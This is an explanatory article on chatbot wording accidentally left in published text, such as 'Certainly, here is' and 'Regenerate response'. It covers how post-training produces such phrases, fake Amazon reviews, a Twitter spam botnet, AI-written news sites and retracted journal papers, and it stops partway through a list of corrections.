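# Chatbot replies left in published text

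## Why a chatbot's draft contains words meant only for the user

Leftover text is wording that a chatbot wrote for its user and that was then published, usually by accident, alongside the text the user had asked for. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, answer typed requests conversationally, and people use them to draft journal articles, product reviews, news stories and emails. In one well-known case, the introduction to a 2024 paper on lithium battery components in the journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* starts with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". The journal later retracted the paper.

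Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, infers that the authors asked a chatbot for an introduction and copied its preamble along with the result. If so, the first nine words of the reply, up to a colon, were meant for the user. "Certainly" expresses agreement to a request, "possible" implies that the user can reject the text, and "your topic" refers to a topic the user supplied. A reader of the journal made no request and supplied no topic, but can make sense of the sentence after the colon, which is about the promise of lithium-metal batteries. The published text has no space after the colon, as one would expect if a line break was lost between the chat window and the manuscript.

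The user is the person who asks the chatbot for text. The final reader is the person who will read the finished text, such as a journal's subscriber, a shopper or the recipient of an email. The draft is the part of the reply that the user asked for and means to use. The user and the final reader are often the same person. Someone who asks how to descale a kettle reads the answer and acts on it, so a "Certainly" at the top does no harm. It becomes a problem only when the user passes the reply on to someone else.

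Leftover chatbot text is a narrower category than prose that sounds like AI. Wikipedia's advice page for its volunteer editors on signs of AI writing lists "indelible mark" and "evolving landscape" among the phrases to watch for. Those phrases may be bad writing, but they are part of the draft and meant for the encyclopedia's reader. "As of my last knowledge update" is meant for the chatbot's user, so rewording it would not make it fit the article.

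### The kinds of leftover text

| Kind | What it does for the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opener | Acknowledges the request before the draft begins | "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic" |
| Closing offer | Proposes further help after the draft | "If you want, I can also write a shorter version." |
| Cutoff disclaimer | Warns that the model's knowledge ends at a certain date | "As of my last knowledge update in September 2023" |
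| Refusal | Declines the request | "I'm very sorry, but I don't have access to real-time information" |
| Request for more details | Asks for facts that the user left out | "If you have additional details or context about SMO or CSMO, please provide them" |
| Unfilled placeholder | Marks a gap for the user to fill | "Dear [customer's name]" |
| Interface label | Names a button beside the reply | "Regenerate response" |
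| Working notes | Report what an AI agent is doing or about to do | "Next I'll check the figures and update the second paragraph." |

The opener, the cutoff disclaimer, the refusal, the request for details and the button label come from published papers that Glynn collected. The other three examples show typical wording.

Most of these kinds appear before or after the draft, so a user who notices them can delete them without changing the draft. A placeholder is harder to remove because it is inside the draft, where the model lacked a fact that only the user had. A refusal may leave the user with no usable draft. In the medical case report that contained the apology in the table, the concluding sentence breaks off after "the management of bilateral iatrogenic" and is followed by "I'm very sorry". An interface label comes from the web page around the reply, not from the model.

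The cutoff disclaimer is the kind most likely to mislead a final reader. Glynn's example comes from a review of a possible treatment for COVID-19, where the sentence goes on to call the clinical data limited. The user can tell from the date that newer trials may exist. A journal reader who makes any sense of "my last knowledge update" will naturally take it to mean the authors' own. Disclaimers have also continued to appear after the fixed cutoff date fell out of use. By October 2026, Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing listed hedging disclaimers about the availability of sources among the most common signs of newly added AI text.

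Working notes come from AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and report on it as they go.

### How a model comes to write them

A language model starts out with no user. In pre-training, developers train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous body of text. The resulting base model only continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, compares two versions of a small model, Ministral 3B. The base version treats an instruction as text to complete, while the tuned version treats it as a question to answer helpfully. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models given a question tend to repeat it, invent further questions, add background, or answer it in a form that people don't much like. These responses aren't useful from an assistant, but they don't include small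 talk with a user.

Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect instructions, pair each one with a desired response, and train the model on the pairs with the same next-token objective as before. Each example is now a request followed by an answer, so the most likely continuation of a request becomes a reply to the person who made it. If the sample responses open with a courtesy, the model learns to produce the courtesy along with the answer, because the objective doesn't distinguish between them.

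Reinforcement learning comes next. In the version that uses human feedback, raters judge replies, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers then train the chatbot's model to score well with that second model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) draws attention to a mismatch here: the training adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens, but the reward typically belongs to a whole utterance or turn. In the simplest form of the method, if $x$ is the request, $y$ a reply of $T$ tokens and $r$ the reply's score, the change to the model's weights $\theta$ is

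$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; r(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. The score stands outside the sum. Every token in the reply gets the same multiplier, whether it belongs to the introduction or to "Certainly, here is".

This doesn't prove that raters like openers. Developers normally compare each score with the average for other replies to the same request, so training doesn't consistently encourage or discourage an opener that makes no difference to the raters. But raters score the opener and the draft together, and they judge the reply as if they were the user who asked for it, so they have little reason to mark down a polite first line. The shopper or the journal's reader would have a reason, but they don't rate the replies.

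Cutoff disclaimers and refusals have a more deliberate origin. Glynn notes that developers train chatbots to warn users of their limitations, including the end date of their training data. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and two universities, adds that post-training typically includes safety constraints, which steer the model away from certain classes of response. So a model that apologizes to the user for lacking a patient's records is doing roughly what its developers wanted.

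The reply reaches the user as one block of text, with at most a colon and a line break to show where the draft begins, and the user selects it and pastes it. Stray button labels are good evidence of this copying. Early versions of ChatGPT had a button marked "Regenerate response", which produced a second attempt, and those two words can hardly get into a manuscript unless someone copied part of the page without looking. In a correction that Glynn quotes, one group of authors admitted that they had used ChatGPT to edit the English of some new passages and, in their haste, "neglected to remove the phrase".

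People who expect a machine to process the reply tend to be more careful to exclude conversational text. Chatterji and colleagues had a model sort users' messages into categories so they could count them, and for one of the sorting tasks they told it to "only give the number and no other text". A user who wants an email can also ask for only the email, but has to think to do so.

### Which words post-training changes

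Lin and colleagues looked for the effects of post-training by comparing tuned models with their base models. They gave a question to a tuned model, such as Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, and recorded its answer, always taking the most probable token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token that the tuned model had produced. They called the position unshifted if the base model also ranked that token first, marginal if it ranked it second or third, and shifted if it ranked it any lower.

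Over 1,000 test questions, 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted, and 92.2 percent were either unshifted or marginal. For three pairs of models with about seven billion parameters each, between 5 and 7 percent of positions were shifted. So in at least nine positions out of ten, the base model ranked the tuned model's word among its top three candidates.

Many of the shifted words are common in leftover chatbot text. "Thank" (as in "Thank you for reaching out!"), "Of" (course), "Great" (question), "glad" and "Here" begin openers, while "Sorry", "cannot" and the stem "apolog" appear in refusals. Lin and colleagues also found that tuned models often produce tokens that encourage the user to keep asking questions, as closing offers do. Words that carried facts mostly did not shift. In an answer about the Chihuahua, for example, the breed's name, weight and length were all at unshifted positions.

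The shifts also cluster at the start of the answer. The gap between the two models' predictions then shrinks, and soon after the fifth token the tuned model's choice ranks, on average, within the base model's top five. A base model given only the words "Thank you for asking! The" will continue with a fluent answer. This suggests that in the battery paper, the influence of post-training fades near the colon. A base model would have been unlikely to produce the opener, but it could probably have written much of the introduction once the opener was there.

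Which stage of post-training is responsible is less clear. Two of the three tuned models, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, had only supervised fine-tuning, yet "Here" was still among the frequently shifted words. A model therefore seems able to learn openers by imitating sample replies, without any rater scoring its own output. This evidence is a little weaker because Vicuna's sample replies came from conversations with ChatGPT, so they may have reflected the preferences of OpenAI's raters.

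Another experiment by Lin and colleagues helps show whether a judge of whole replies rewards this manner. They put a few worked examples before each question to a base model, without training it further. With plain examples, Llama-2-7b averaged 3.23 out of 5 for engagement and 3.32 for helpfulness, with GPT-4 as the judge. Then they used a system prompt and three restyled examples, which began by affirming the question and ended with an engaging summary. The scores rose to 4.65 and 4.22. The replies also more than doubled in length, from about 87 words to 200, and contained more detail, so the courtesies can't explain the whole increase, though a judge scoring engagement was unlikely to penalize them.

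These findings all date from 2023 and come from models that are small by current standards. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison with newer models, using a stricter test that counts two models as agreeing at a position only if they share the same top choice. Disagreement between an ordinary instruction-tuned model and a base model again fell along the reply and stayed low. For reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, the rate of disagreement with non-reasoning models dropped to about 0.2, then climbed back to around 0.3 and stayed there. The disagreement came from the words "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively", mostly at the beginnings of sentences.

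Training seems to explain the result better than size does. The reasoning model had 32 billion parameters and the models it was compared with had 1.5 billion, but a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters agreed with the large one throughout. Post-training can therefore scatter phrases that aren't part of the draft and are no use to a final reader, such as "Wait, let me check", through a whole text, as well as put ones like "Certainly" at the top.

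In a second follow-up, *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba studied reinforcement learning alone. The team compared a base model of 32 billion parameters with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They measured how far the models' full predictions differed at each position, not just the rank of one word. More than 83 percent of positions showed almost no change under one training method, and more than 98 percent under the other. The changes were largest near the start of a reply, where openers appear, and rose modestly again toward the end, where closing offers appear.

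That match is only suggestive, because *Sparse but Critical* rewarded correct mathematics, not courtesy. It attributes the early changes to choices about how to tackle the problem, and the late ones to formatting the answer and ending the reply. The study also shows that the earlier finding, that post-training changes only a few words, doesn't hold for every kind of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions, throughout the reply, though again with a rise near the start.

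A few tokens can still be important. When the Qwen team let the base model write but swapped in a small fraction of the trained model's tokens, the gains in accuracy gradually came back. The few tokens in an opener may similarly commit the model to a conversational reply, and the rest of the text follows from that.

### How much chatbot use is writing

Chatbot replies end up in published text only when users want something written, and many do. Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025, took one user message from each, and had a model classify it by topic. Writing made up 36 percent of messages in July 2024 and 24 percent a year later. Among messages that seemed to be about paid work, writing was the largest topic, at around 40 percent.

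Although writing's share of messages fell, the number of writing messages rose, very roughly, from 160 million a day in June 2024 to 630 million a day in June 2025, because total messages grew from about 451 million a day to about 2.6 billion. OpenAI's more recent figures are less exact. Its *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists writing among the three leading uses in the second quarter of 2026, when ChatGPT had more than a billion users. In OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, writing is more common in work messages than in others.

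About two-thirds of the messages in the writing category ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarize existing text, and the rest ask for new text such as an email or a story. Editing carries the same risk as drafting, as the authors who left in the stray button label discovered. The risk may even be higher with editing, though nobody seems to have tested this, because people who get their own paragraph back have reason to think they already know what it says.

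The study doesn't show how many of these replies reach a final reader. Chatterji and colleagues classified what users typed, not what ChatGPT answered, so they have no count of replies with an opener or a closing offer. They also didn't follow the text after it left the chat. Some of it surely went into emails and reports, but a person can translate a letter just to understand it, or ask for a poem and show it to no one. The sample excludes company and university accounts, where a good deal of professional writing must happen.

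Even the 24 percent is uncertain. On a test set of 149 messages, the model's choice of topic agreed only moderately with the majority view of human annotators (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The annotators agreed even less with one another (0.47). It is still safe to say that people ask ChatGPT for help with writing hundreds of millions of times a day. The fraction of replies that people paste into a finished text with the opener included is unknown.

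## Product reviews, bot accounts and journals in 2023

Leftover chatbot text began to attract attention in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of the phrase "As an AI language model". CNBC reported that month, in a story that Newsio republished, that the phrase appeared in Amazon reviews of waist trimmers, car batteries, children's textbooks and other products. At the time, ChatGPT used it to introduce refusals and warnings about its own limits, so often that it became a meme, according to Vice's *AI Spam Is Already Flooding the Internet*. Anyone could find more cases by searching for the phrase.

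### Reviews and product listings on Amazon

One review of maternity shorts begins "As an AI language model, I don't have a body" and, in the same sentence, mentions the importance of comfortable clothing during pregnancy. It then recommends the shorts by their full product name. The person who prompted the chatbot could take the first clause as a fair warning that the recommendation was not based on experience, while a shopper who reads it learns that the review is worth very little.

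Product reviews are probably more likely than most kinds of writing to contain leftover chatbot replies. A review is supposed to describe someone's experience of using a product, which a chatbot doesn't have, so asking for one can trigger the warnings about limitations that models are trained to give. CNBC found a review of an aquarium light in which the chatbot wrote that it had never used such a light, then offered "a sample review" based on the features one might expect.

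Members of Amazon's Vine program, which sends selected reviewers free products in exchange for honest reviews, posted the maternity shorts review and some of the others. They may well have had the shorts or the lamp at home and wanted help with the writing. Other cases look worse. A waist trimmer review that Vice found opens with "Yes, as an AI language model, I can definitely write a positive product review", which shows that the user had asked for a positive one. The user of another account evidently wanted a negative review of foam rings for game controllers, and posted five reviews on the same day.

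The phrase also appeared where people disclosed that they had used AI. One reviewer told readers they had asked an AI to review a book they had written themselves, and pasted in the reply, which began with a refusal. Amazon told both outlets that it suspends or bans people who post fake reviews. Neither outlet counted the reviews it had found.

By January 2024, chatbot refusals were appearing in product names. Tangermann's *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names* describes a dresser whose name was an apology for not fulfilling a request that "goes against OpenAI use policy". The name ended with "helpful and respectful information to users-Brown", where Brown was presumably the dresser's color. The description of a hose included an apology for being unable to use trademarked brand names, and a listing for six outdoor chairs described them as useful for "[task 1], [task 2], and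 [task 3]". After the article came out, Amazon said it had removed the listings.

A person can publish a reply like this by pasting it without reading it, as the waist trimmer reviewer seems to have done. A script can also publish one automatically. It asks the model for a product name and writes the text it receives into the name field. Unless the programmer has added a check, a refusal goes into the field just as "Three-Drawer Dresser" would. The "-Brown" looks like the work of a script, or at least of a bulk upload that added a color to whatever the name field contained, but it's hard to rule out that a seller pasted the reply by hand.

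A script that posts chatbot replies without a check publishes every refusal, so it will probably leave more errors than someone who pastes by hand and has a chance to catch each one.

### The fox8 accounts on Twitter

Scripts were also running accounts on Twitter, now called X. In April 2023 an online researcher known as Conspirador Norteño noticed a set of accounts with few followers that had all posted "I'm sorry, I cannot generate inappropriate or offensive content". He believed that they belonged to a spam network of at least 59,645 accounts, Vice reported. His work helped inspire Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, to try the same approach more systematically. (A botnet, in this sense, is a group of automated accounts under common control.)

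Yang and Menczer used a phrase search, which looks through a database for wording that chatbots use and human authors almost never do. They searched tweets from October 2022 to late April 2023 for "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of those accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people who were posting or retweeting ChatGPT's answers, and that the other 24 were probably bots. If the sample was representative, around 2,200 of the accounts were bots, though with only 100 checked, the true number could easily be 1,500 or 3,000.

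During the manual check, Yang and Menczer noticed that some of the likely bots kept linking to the same three websites: fox8.news (unconnected with the real news outlet at fox8.com), cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. All three sites dated from the same two days in February 2023, shared an IP address and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Searching for the phrase had found the bots but also thousands of people who were only talking about ChatGPT, so the researchers used the shared links to separate them. They selected the 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three sites and named the group "fox8". These accounts followed one another, posted stolen selfies and mainly promoted cryptocurrency.

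The total of 1,140 includes only bots that had posted the phrase by mistake at least once. The search returned 9,112 accounts that had posted it, and Yang and Menczer used the 7,972 that weren't part of fox8 as a comparison group, which leaves exactly 1,140. If the same operator ran other accounts that never posted the phrase, the search couldn't have found them.

Even these accounts rarely made the mistake. Yang and Menczer collected up to 200 recent tweets from each one and found 1,205 that revealed the use of a chatbot, or about one per account. The accounts had posted an average of 150 tweets, so the rate was roughly one tweet in a hundred. That may overstate how often such bots make the mistake, because the study included only accounts that had made it at least once.

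The tweets that exposed the bots are also an unrepresentative sample of what the operator asked for. About 81 percent were refusals to write something harmful, hateful or negative. Another 12 percent came from requests the model couldn't fulfill, as when it replied that it couldn't browse Twitter to read the tweet it was supposed to answer. Only 2 percent were positive posts. Yang and Menczer warn against concluding that the botnet mostly produced abuse, since a malicious request is much more likely to trigger a refusal, whereas a cheerful tweet about bitcoin would have contained no sign that a chatbot wrote it.

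Operators could have prevented nearly all of these posts with a filter that discards any reply containing one of a few telltale phrases. Yang and Menczer expected operators to add such a filter or switch to freely available models without safeguards. They called the fox8 botnet "likely the tip of the iceberg" because other operators might be less careless.

The tools that might have found the more careful bots did badly. Botometer, a bot detector from Menczer's laboratory, rated almost all the fox8 accounts as human. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, rated even the tweets that contained the chatbot's refusals as having a near-zero probability of being AI-written. A detector from OpenAI did better when half the accounts were fox8 bots and half were people. But it labeled 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts as bots, and when Yang and Menczer looked through the 250 with the highest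 scores, only a few seemed suspicious. Very short tweets were part of the problem, since "thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60 out of 100. A phrase search misses a great deal, but the text it finds is nearly always a chatbot's.

### Chatbot error messages on news sites

In April 2023, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites and licenses its ratings to advertisers, searched for typical chatbot phrases on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and a media monitoring platform. They then checked other articles on each site for more such phrases and ran articles through GPTZero. They identified 49 sites in seven languages that appeared to be mostly or entirely AI-written (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023, *Rise of the Newsbots*).

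All 49 sites had published at least one article with an error message such as "I cannot complete this prompt". This follows from the search method, which would have missed any site without such a message, so it doesn't show how common these messages are on AI-written news sites. The GPTZero check adds limited assurance because the tool did poorly on the fox8 tweets, although a news article gives a detector far more text to work with. Of the 29 sites that listed contact details, two confirmed to NewsGuard that they had used AI.

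Some of the articles show the kind of automation that probably produced the brown dresser. A headline on CountyLocalNews.com reads "Death News : Sorry, I cannot fulfill this prompt" and continues with a short lecture on vaccine conspiracy theories. The site seems to have put its usual label in front of the chatbot's reply. An article on CelebritiesDeaths.com announced that President Biden had died and gave a paragraph of details, followed by an apology for being unable to write misleading content. A refusal can therefore come after the chatbot has already written some of the misleading text.

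Not every stray placeholder comes from a chatbot. In one of NewsGuard's examples, the founder's name appeared as "[Your Name]" on the "About Us" page of HistoryFact.in, but the page linked to a free fill-in-the-blanks tool for generating such pages. Many of the other sites used similar tools.

NewsGuard later raised its count to 125 sites in ten languages. *Plagiarism-Bot?* (Brewster, Wang and Palmer, August 2023) described 37 sites that used chatbots to rewrite articles from CNN, Reuters, *The New York Times* and other outlets without credit. One of them, TopGolf.kr, published a rewritten *Wired* story on the day the original appeared. Its headline began with a disclaimer about the preferences of human readers and then offered "a few alternative options for the title", but there was probably no one to choose between them. The site had published a dozen articles with messages like this in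 three months, and all of them were still online when NewsGuard checked in late August.

Another of the sites, Walli.us, left in an opening line describing the text below as a paraphrase "to avoid plagiarism". NewsGuard ran the article through Grammarly's plagiarism checker, which rated it completely original.

Menczer told Brewster and colleagues that these were the mistakes of "careless bad actors". He said the problem was so easy to fix that one could assume many more people were being at least a little more careful. NewsGuard guessed that hundreds or even thousands of other sites were doing the same thing without leaving an error message. This is plausible, but a phrase search cannot confirm it because the search finds only sites that left an error message.

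### "Regenerate response" in journals

Several people are supposed to read a journal article before it is published, so leftover chatbot text was more surprising in journals than on content farms, whose articles may go online unread. In October 2023 Retraction Watch, a website that follows retractions and misconduct in science, reported on a new paper in *Environmental Science and Pollution Research* about using renewable energy to clean up polluted soil. The words "Regenerate response" appeared at the end of a methods section.

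"Regenerate response" was the label of ChatGPT's old retry button. Anyone who selected too far down the page when copying an answer could copy the label too, which would explain why it tends to appear at the end of a passage. A script that gets its text directly from the model doesn't receive the label, so a person almost certainly did the copying.

The label doesn't show what the person asked for. It looks the same whether the chatbot polished the authors' own paragraph or made up a methods section. The phrase "As an AI language model, I" is more revealing because the chatbot wrote it as part of its answer. Retraction Watch called that phrase an even more egregious sign.

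Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, had found it in nine papers. He had also flagged more than 30 papers containing "Regenerate response" on PubPeer, a site where researchers comment on published work. One of the first of these to have consequences appeared in *Physica Scripta* in August 2023. Its authors admitted using ChatGPT, Futurism reported, and the publisher retracted the paper because they hadn't declared it. Journals use such retractions to punish undeclared AI use, meaning AI use in writing that authors didn't state although the journal's rules required it.

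Cabanac didn't object to researchers using software to help them write. He isn't a native English speaker and uses translation tools himself, but he checks the results. He considered it unacceptable for a chatbot to supply things the researchers never had in mind, such as invented data or references to works they hadn't read. He was also baffled that the coauthors, editors, referees, copy editors and typesetters had all missed the label on the soil paper. He suggested that the paper might have come from a paper mill, a business that sells places on the author lists of often fabricated papers. The corresponding author didn't reply to questions, and the publisher, Springer Nature, said it was investigating.

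A reader's comment below the story points to a conference abstract whose last sentence ends "using these modalities regenerate response .", with a small "r" and a period. A person or a program had apparently edited the button label to fit the sentence instead of removing it.

### How many Amazon reviews chatbots write

Menczer told Vice that the glitches people were spotting were "only a very tiny tip of the iceberg", and Retraction Watch made the same comparison for journals. Phrase searches couldn't measure how much chatbot text had no such glitches, but there are now some estimates for Amazon reviews that don't depend on leftover text.

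Pangram, which sells an AI detector, used its software to check 30,000 front-page Amazon reviews of 500 best-selling products. Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, reports that it flagged 909 of them with high confidence. Pangram has an interest in the result, since the article recommends its detector to worried shoppers. The article gives no error rate for this kind of text, which is a serious omission when so few reviews are flagged. If the detector wrongly flagged one human review in a hundred, those errors would make up about a third of the total.

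*Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content* (Knight, Bart and Yang, 2025) analyzes 124,513 Amazon reviews of cameras and related products using ZeroGPT, a detector from another company. The three are academics with no detector to sell. Their sample includes reviews from before ChatGPT existed. ZeroGPT flagged about 3 percent of those, and nearly all of them must have been false alarms. After ChatGPT's release, the share rose to about 6 percent by the autumn of 2023. The increase of about three percentage points is a better guide to chatbot use than the full 6 percent.

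The two similar results don't confirm each other, because they come from different detectors, products and years. If both were right, AI use in Amazon reviews would hardly have grown between 2023 and 2025, which is difficult to believe. Amazon may have become better at removing such reviews, or reviewers and newer models may have become better at escaping detection. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* cites research by Balázs Kovács of Yale, who found that people can't tell AI-written reviews from human ones and that short texts may also fool some detectors.

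Still, even 1 percent of Amazon's reviews would be far more than the handful that CNBC and Vice described. The exact ratio is unknown, because Spero doesn't say how many of the 909 flagged reviews contained a phrase like "As an AI language model".

The flagged reviews were not necessarily fake, either. Of the 909, 93 percent had Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge, which indicates that the reviewer bought the product. Spero takes this as a reason to distrust the badge, but it is equally consistent with real customers asking a chatbot to write up their opinions, as the Vine members may have done.

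*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) also relies on the verified badge, but it doesn't use detectors. It uses more than 13 million Trustpilot reviews to study the week after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices. Verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience, served as the control group, on the assumption that chatbots wrote fewer of them. After these events, especially new releases, ratings in unverified reviews fell slightly relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star reviews. Lerman and colleagues suspect that firms were attacking their competitors. If many verified reviews are also AI-written, as Pangram's figures suggest for Amazon, the comparison will tend to understate the effect of AI. The method detects only changes around particular dates, and Lerman and colleagues say it can't show what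 share of all reviews chatbots write.

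## Journal articles in 2024 that began "Certainly, here is"

In March 2024, two papers in journals published by Elsevier, one of the largest academic publishers, embarrassed the company and led people to search for similar phrases elsewhere. One was the lithium battery paper that begins "Certainly, here is", and the other was the medical case report whose conclusion breaks off into an apology from "an AI language model".

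### The two papers and what became of them

The battery paper has five authors and describes a new separator, the porous sheet that keeps a battery's two electrodes apart. It appeared in the March 2024 volume of *Surfaces and Interfaces*, and its opening words were circulating before the end of the month. On March 20, David Crotty, a biologist turned publisher, wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that Elsevier had neither changed nor retracted the paper. The journal retracted it later that year. Four of the formal notices Glynn had collected by November name ChatGPT as the tool the authors used, but the battery paper's notice isn't one of them.

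The case report, by Raneem Bader, Ashraf Imam and six coauthors, concerns a four-month-old girl in whom medical treatment had injured two blood vessels that supply the liver. *Radiology Case Reports* accepted the paper on February 12, 2024. It was in the June issue but was online by mid-March, when people began quoting the apology. Guillaume Cabanac, who had flagged the "Regenerate response" papers the year before, posted screenshots on PubPeer that month.

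In the leftover text after the apology, the chatbot offered general information about such injuries and recommended consulting a medical professional with access to the patient's records, and perhaps a liver surgeon.

One of the authors apologized on PubPeer and said the team had uploaded the wrong file when submitting its revision. The author explained that a coauthor had used an AI tool and that the team had decided to cut the paragraph because it added nothing, but the author had apparently failed to save the edit. The author also maintained that "we did not use AI tools to write anything", which seems to contradict the admission about the coauthor. The apology included a replacement conclusion, which the authors said they had written themselves. It recommends recognizing the injury quickly and leaving treatment to experienced surgeons in a specialized center.

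The paragraph could plausibly have reached the journal because someone uploaded the wrong file. That doesn't explain why nobody removed it in the later stages, when authors normally get a chance to check the typeset pages.

On May 22, 100 days after accepting the report, the journal announced its removal. *Removal notice to "Successful management of an Iatrogenic portal vein…"* (Bader, Imam and colleagues, 2024) gives the lack of informed patient consent as the reason and says that both the editors-in-chief and the authors requested the removal. According to Glynn, the notice also says that using generative AI breached journal policy, but does not give this as the reason for the decision. The chatbot's apology may have drawn the journal's attention to the paper, but the notice does not show whether the editors would have acted on the AI text alone.

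A retracted article normally stays online with a warning, but removal takes down the text, which makes sense if the text includes a patient's details without permission. Glynn refers readers to Cabanac's screenshots for the original wording.

Another explanation appeared in the comments below Crotty's article. One commenter believed that one of the papers contained a ChatGPT summary that had been found lacking and rejected, then pasted in by accident. Another had seen only a secondhand report of one author's account, which didn't mention finding the text lacking. Neither commenter said which paper they meant. A rejected summary fits the case report better, since its damaged paragraph begins "In summary", whereas the battery paper evidently included a reply to a request for an introduction.

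### How such a sentence gets past everyone

Crotty thought that these cases were very rare but that there was no excuse for even one. He pointed out that the text might not have been there when the reviewers read the paper. It could have entered at submission, during revision, after acceptance or in the page proofs, and the checks differ at each stage.

A manuscript gets the most scrutiny when it is first submitted. An editor and reviewers read it, and many publishers also run software that checks for plagiarism, manipulated images or signs of a paper mill. This software isn't designed to find phrases like "Certainly, here is". A plagiarism checker, for example, looks for passages that match existing publications, and a chatbot's reply usually doesn't match any.

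Glynn suggests that some reviewers don't know how chatbots write, so a conversational phrase or a stray "I" doesn't make them think of AI. But "as an AI language model" is hard to miss, and even a reviewer who had never used a chatbot should notice something wrong with "my last knowledge update".

When reviewers and editors read a revised manuscript, they may check only the sections where they requested changes and miss anything new elsewhere. The publishing specialist Angela Cochran had described how some authors exploit this to add hundreds of citations that improve their own metrics. A single new paragraph is much easier to overlook than hundreds of citations.

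The case report's author blamed a mistake at this stage, but that doesn't show whether the reviewers saw the paragraph. They received it if it was in the first submission and the authors meant to delete it, but they may not have if a coauthor added it during revision.

Lisa Hinchliffe, another commentator on publishing, had suggested that authors might be adding chatbot text after acceptance, when the reviewers have finished their work. At that stage, someone reads the whole paper only if the journal pays for copyediting.

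The last opportunity is the page proofs, the typeset pages that authors correct before publication. Most journals outsource typesetting, and Crotty says many assume the vendor has done its job and don't check each paper closely unless someone raises a problem. An author's late correction can therefore reach print with little editorial attention.

One commenter found it far-fetched that the text was added in proof and thought it more likely that some manuscripts don't get a careful review. Another replied that people can make a cut-and-paste error while correcting proofs as easily as at any other time. The position of the text offers slight evidence. The apology in the case report is near the end, where a tired reader might skim. The battery paper's introduction begins with the chatbot text, so it is perhaps easier to believe that the text was added late than that an editor and several reviewers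 all missed it. Comparing the successive versions in the journal's files would settle the question, and Crotty urged the journals involved to do this kind of audit.

The coauthors had reason to catch the chatbot text, wherever it came in. One former researcher said in the comments that they couldn't imagine failing to check every character of every draft. But when a paper has eight authors, each can easily assume that someone else has read the final version.

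A copyeditor in the discussion blamed cuts in editing, arguing that no proper copyeditor would let such sentences through, so the journals could not have employed any. According to this commenter, the big publishers instead buy spelling and grammar checks from outsourcing firms, at a quarter of what the commenter earned, or give the job to layout staff. Copyeditors are usually the first people to read a whole manuscript after peer review, so without them nobody reads the full text at that stage.

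The copyeditor had a professional stake in this argument and offered no evidence about the two journals. But the argument is consistent with Crotty's description of the business, in which human editorial staff time is the most expensive part of publishing and journals try to save it.

Another commenter wanted a human editor to make the last check of every paper, with a record of each change the author had made. They thought publishers could no longer simply trust authors to behave responsibly at the proof stage. Someone replied that this would make publishing slower and more expensive, when journals are under pressure to be faster and cheaper. One editor-in-chief read every submission and had recently caught a handful of probable AI manuscripts from their bland "word salad".

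Searching for known chatbot phrases would take far less work. Crotty recommended running automated checks at several points in the process, not just at submission, which would also cover text added later. Someone would still have to review the results, because papers about chatbots legitimately quote the same phrases.

### The rule that authors must declare AI use

Elsevier allowed authors to use a chatbot to help with their writing but required them to disclose it. Most large publishers had adopted the same position by then. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, set it out in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. The committee said that an AI tool can't be an author, and that authors who use one in writing a manuscript must disclose which tool they used and how, in the methods section or somewhere similar.

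Glynn lists 16 publishers and professional bodies that require this declaration, including Springer, Wiley, Sage and Taylor & Francis. All except the engineering institute IEEE and the publisher PLOS also state that AI can't be an author.

AI authors are banned because an author must take responsibility for a paper's content, which a language model can't do. That responsibility stays with the person who chose to use the model's text. The declaration tells readers that a chatbot helped to write a passage, so they can check it more carefully for the facts and references that chatbots sometimes make up. Glynn compares this with the way science handles conflicts of interest, where journals came to ask researchers to disclose a competing interest instead of treating it as disqualifying.

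The two papers showed that the rule is hard to apply when authors say they included a chatbot's text by accident. One commenter on Crotty's article reasoned that if the authors had decided against the chatbot's text and pasted it in by mistake, they had not deliberately used AI and had nothing to declare. Another thought the missing declaration was a more serious failing than the sloppy editing. The first argument might excuse the authors' intentions, but readers were still given a chatbot's words under the authors' names.

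Journals have some freedom in how they respond to undeclared chatbot use. Elsevier's *Article Correction, Retraction and Removal Policy* allows retraction for a breach of a journal's publishing policies if the breach has made the editor lose confidence in the article's validity or integrity, so undeclared use doesn't automatically lead to retraction.

The notices are also not always clear about what happened. The soil paper that contained "Regenerate response" was retracted in 2024. According to Glynn, the retraction note mentions only "nonstandard phrases", not AI.

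Corrections short of retraction often left the article in breach of the rule. Glynn found five formal ones, four of which failed to fix the problem:

- *Toxins* deleted the button label but added no declaration to the article.
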